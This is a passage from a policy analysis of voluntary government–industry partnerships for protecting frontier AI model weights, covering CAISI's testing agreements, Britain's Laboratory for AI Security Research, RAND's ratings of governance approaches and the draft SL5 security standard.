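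The agreements also cover "targeted research" on AI capabilities and security, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* promises "other research" besides the evaluations. This research could include a joint study of how to protect weights, and the agreements give the partners a relationship to build on. But permission to do research does not provide a budget or a program. A study of tamper-resistant hardware would still need a laboratory, a chip company and terms for any inventions.

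Testing has already improved security in at least one case. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The flaws could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using. This is a good result for a small team, though software flaws are far quicker to fix than chip flaws.

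CAISI's position has weakened since then. In May it had a newly appointed director, Chris Fall. By November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) was describing a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The center had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), another version of the same Associated Press story, reports that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office.

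Direct access to the White House could help CAISI get a quick decision when a model looks dangerous. It also makes it easier for political staff to influence a test result, and outsiders cannot check results that CAISI no longer publishes. A company has to trust CAISI to keep its secrets and to judge its model on the evidence. If a rival has better political connections, the company has reason to doubt that the judgment will be impartial.

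The wider arrangements are no more open. Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that in July, after a June executive order, the government was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, so smaller developers that had not seen it could not copy good practice from it.

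Formally, a company would lose nothing by ignoring CAISI, but it would be taking a risk, because the same government put export controls on two Anthropic models for 18 days. Axios reports that the NSA also reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays Axios's comparison of this process to a secret regulatory regime. If that is accurate, the companies' cooperation is less voluntary than the agreements suggest.

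### Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research

The British government started by funding research instead of making testing agreements. In November 2024 it announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research with an initial £8.22 million, about $10 million, and invited companies to add funding and expertise. The founding partners included GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its National Cyber Security Centre. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast also joined. Plexal, a company that runs programs for startups, connects the laboratory with industry.

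Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, this partnership can combine open publication by university researchers with guidance from GCHQ, which can tell the partners which questions matter without explaining how it knows. The UK government also planned to work with close allies, starting with the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

The laboratory could start with only £8.22 million because it is a partnership of existing institutions. That would pay for a few dozen researchers for about two years, but not for a series of prototype accelerators. Its research covers the security of AI in general and AI's effects on national security, so the theft of weights is only one part of it. Its results are hard to judge from outside because agencies such as GCHQ do much of their work in secret.

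No American AI company depends on the laboratory for money or approval, so any of them can ignore it. The laboratory is more useful to the United States as a model than as a partner that could secure American data centers. An American version would need the NSA in GCHQ's role and a chip company among the founders.

### How RAND ranks voluntary approaches

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a RAND study, compares four ways of getting AI companies to improve their security. It draws on seven sets of American security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and on interviews with experts from government and industry. Its ratings are judgments informed by these cases, since none of the four arrangements fully exists yet.

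| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Approval required to sell AI to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with voluntary government collaboration | Low | Low | High |

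The industry-led option would be a new consortium with committees to write standards, accredit auditors and settle disputes. Government officials could attend but not vote. Companies would join voluntarily and then be bound by the rules. Independent auditors would check the companies, a public register would list those that passed, and a company that refused to fix a problem could lose its certificate.

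RAND rates this option medium-low because a company that dislikes a strict rule can stay out, which would tempt the consortium to write rules that everyone already meets. Mitch and colleagues add that industry bodies in other fields, such as those that set reliability rules for the power grid and security rules for payment cards, have relied on government-authorized powers that the AI industry lacks.

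The power grid is a better example than payment cards. Card companies and banks enforce card rules mainly through contracts with shops, which cannot easily refuse because they need to accept cards. Large cloud providers could put similar pressure on chip suppliers, as Microsoft and Google may do with Caliptra. AI companies are harder to pressure this way because the most capable models have few substitutes, and a customer may not want to give one up over a missing certificate.

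Mitch and colleagues acknowledge the main counterargument, which is that industry engineers know which protections work at scale and which only add cost, and that a more complicated control is not always safer. Companies may also take rules more seriously if they helped write them, instead of doing the minimum to pass an inspection. The task force's draft gives this argument some support, because its split between enclaves and research areas is the kind of detail a regulator could easily miss. However, this expertise only helps if companies want strong security, because engineers who know which controls are most effective also know which are most expensive, and companies could use that knowledge to avoid them.

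The lowest rating, for voluntary collaboration, is fair if the goal is to raise security across the whole industry. Mitch and colleagues reason that it would help only in certain areas and only the companies that chose to take part. These limits matter less for research, which normally begins with a few willing partners and a narrow problem. Two companies could develop a secure weight module without the other developers, and a regulator could require it later.

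The study discusses research but does not rate the four approaches on it. It recommends that government and industry build prototype hardware security modules for AI, test confidential computing on very large clusters, and develop hardware that limits how fast weights can leave a site. Mitch and colleagues also checked 126 measures from levels 2 to 4 of RAND's earlier report on model weights against five existing standards and guides. They found no detailed standard for several important measures, including monitoring how software interacts with the weights and simulating attempts to steal them.

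Two other suggestions would help small partnerships at low cost. The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already test defense contractors' systems for free and could do the same for AI companies. The government could also help vet AI companies' employees, as it does for some transportation workers. These checks would fall short of a security clearance, but they would address the task force's doubts about private vetting.

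### Fast and trusted, but with little behind them

The strongest evidence for informal cooperation comes from encryption. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. According to Constantin's account of the Axios report, the companies believed they could plausibly do so with enough computing power. The finding was awkward for the companies and valuable to any spy, but they shared it without a consortium, a patent agreement or a new law.

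The NSA then warned the public sooner than the companies had expected, telling operators of national security systems on December 2 to adopt post-quantum encryption immediately. Few of the larger bodies could have moved from a private warning to public guidance within a few months, and SEMATECH spent longer than that on its first operating plan.

The same episode shows that this kind of cooperation gives no one much control. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the research and use it, yet the companies remain responsible for their own security. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat that security as its own responsibility, not as a private business decision.

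The task force has also been fast, publishing its draft a year after it was founded, about as long as Natcast took to start admitting members. Participants can speak candidly because the group does not regulate them, and they had little to negotiate because a standard contains few inventions worth owning. A partnership that built hardware would lose some of these advantages once its members had something to patent.

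Money is a more immediate limit. The AI Safety Fund and the British laboratory's initial budget together total about $20 million, a tenth of SEMATECH's annual spending in the late 1980s. Neither has a steady income large enough to employ hardware engineers for the five years or more that SL5 may take. Small bodies also depend heavily on a few people, as CAISI's loss of a permanent leader shows.

A standard can become binding later even if its writers have no power to enforce it. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 standard as a supplement to NIST's SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls that federal agencies already use. An agency buying AI services could therefore add the SL5 requirements to a contract without learning a new system. Under RAND's design for federal approval, companies whose models handle Secret and Top Secret data would similarly be expected to reach about SL5.

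Making version 0.1 compulsory would be a mistake, because answers to its open questions could change the design of a whole data center. An agency could pay for one pilot site that follows the draft, let the task force's engineers correct what fails, and have a government team, rather than the company's security chief, inspect the building.
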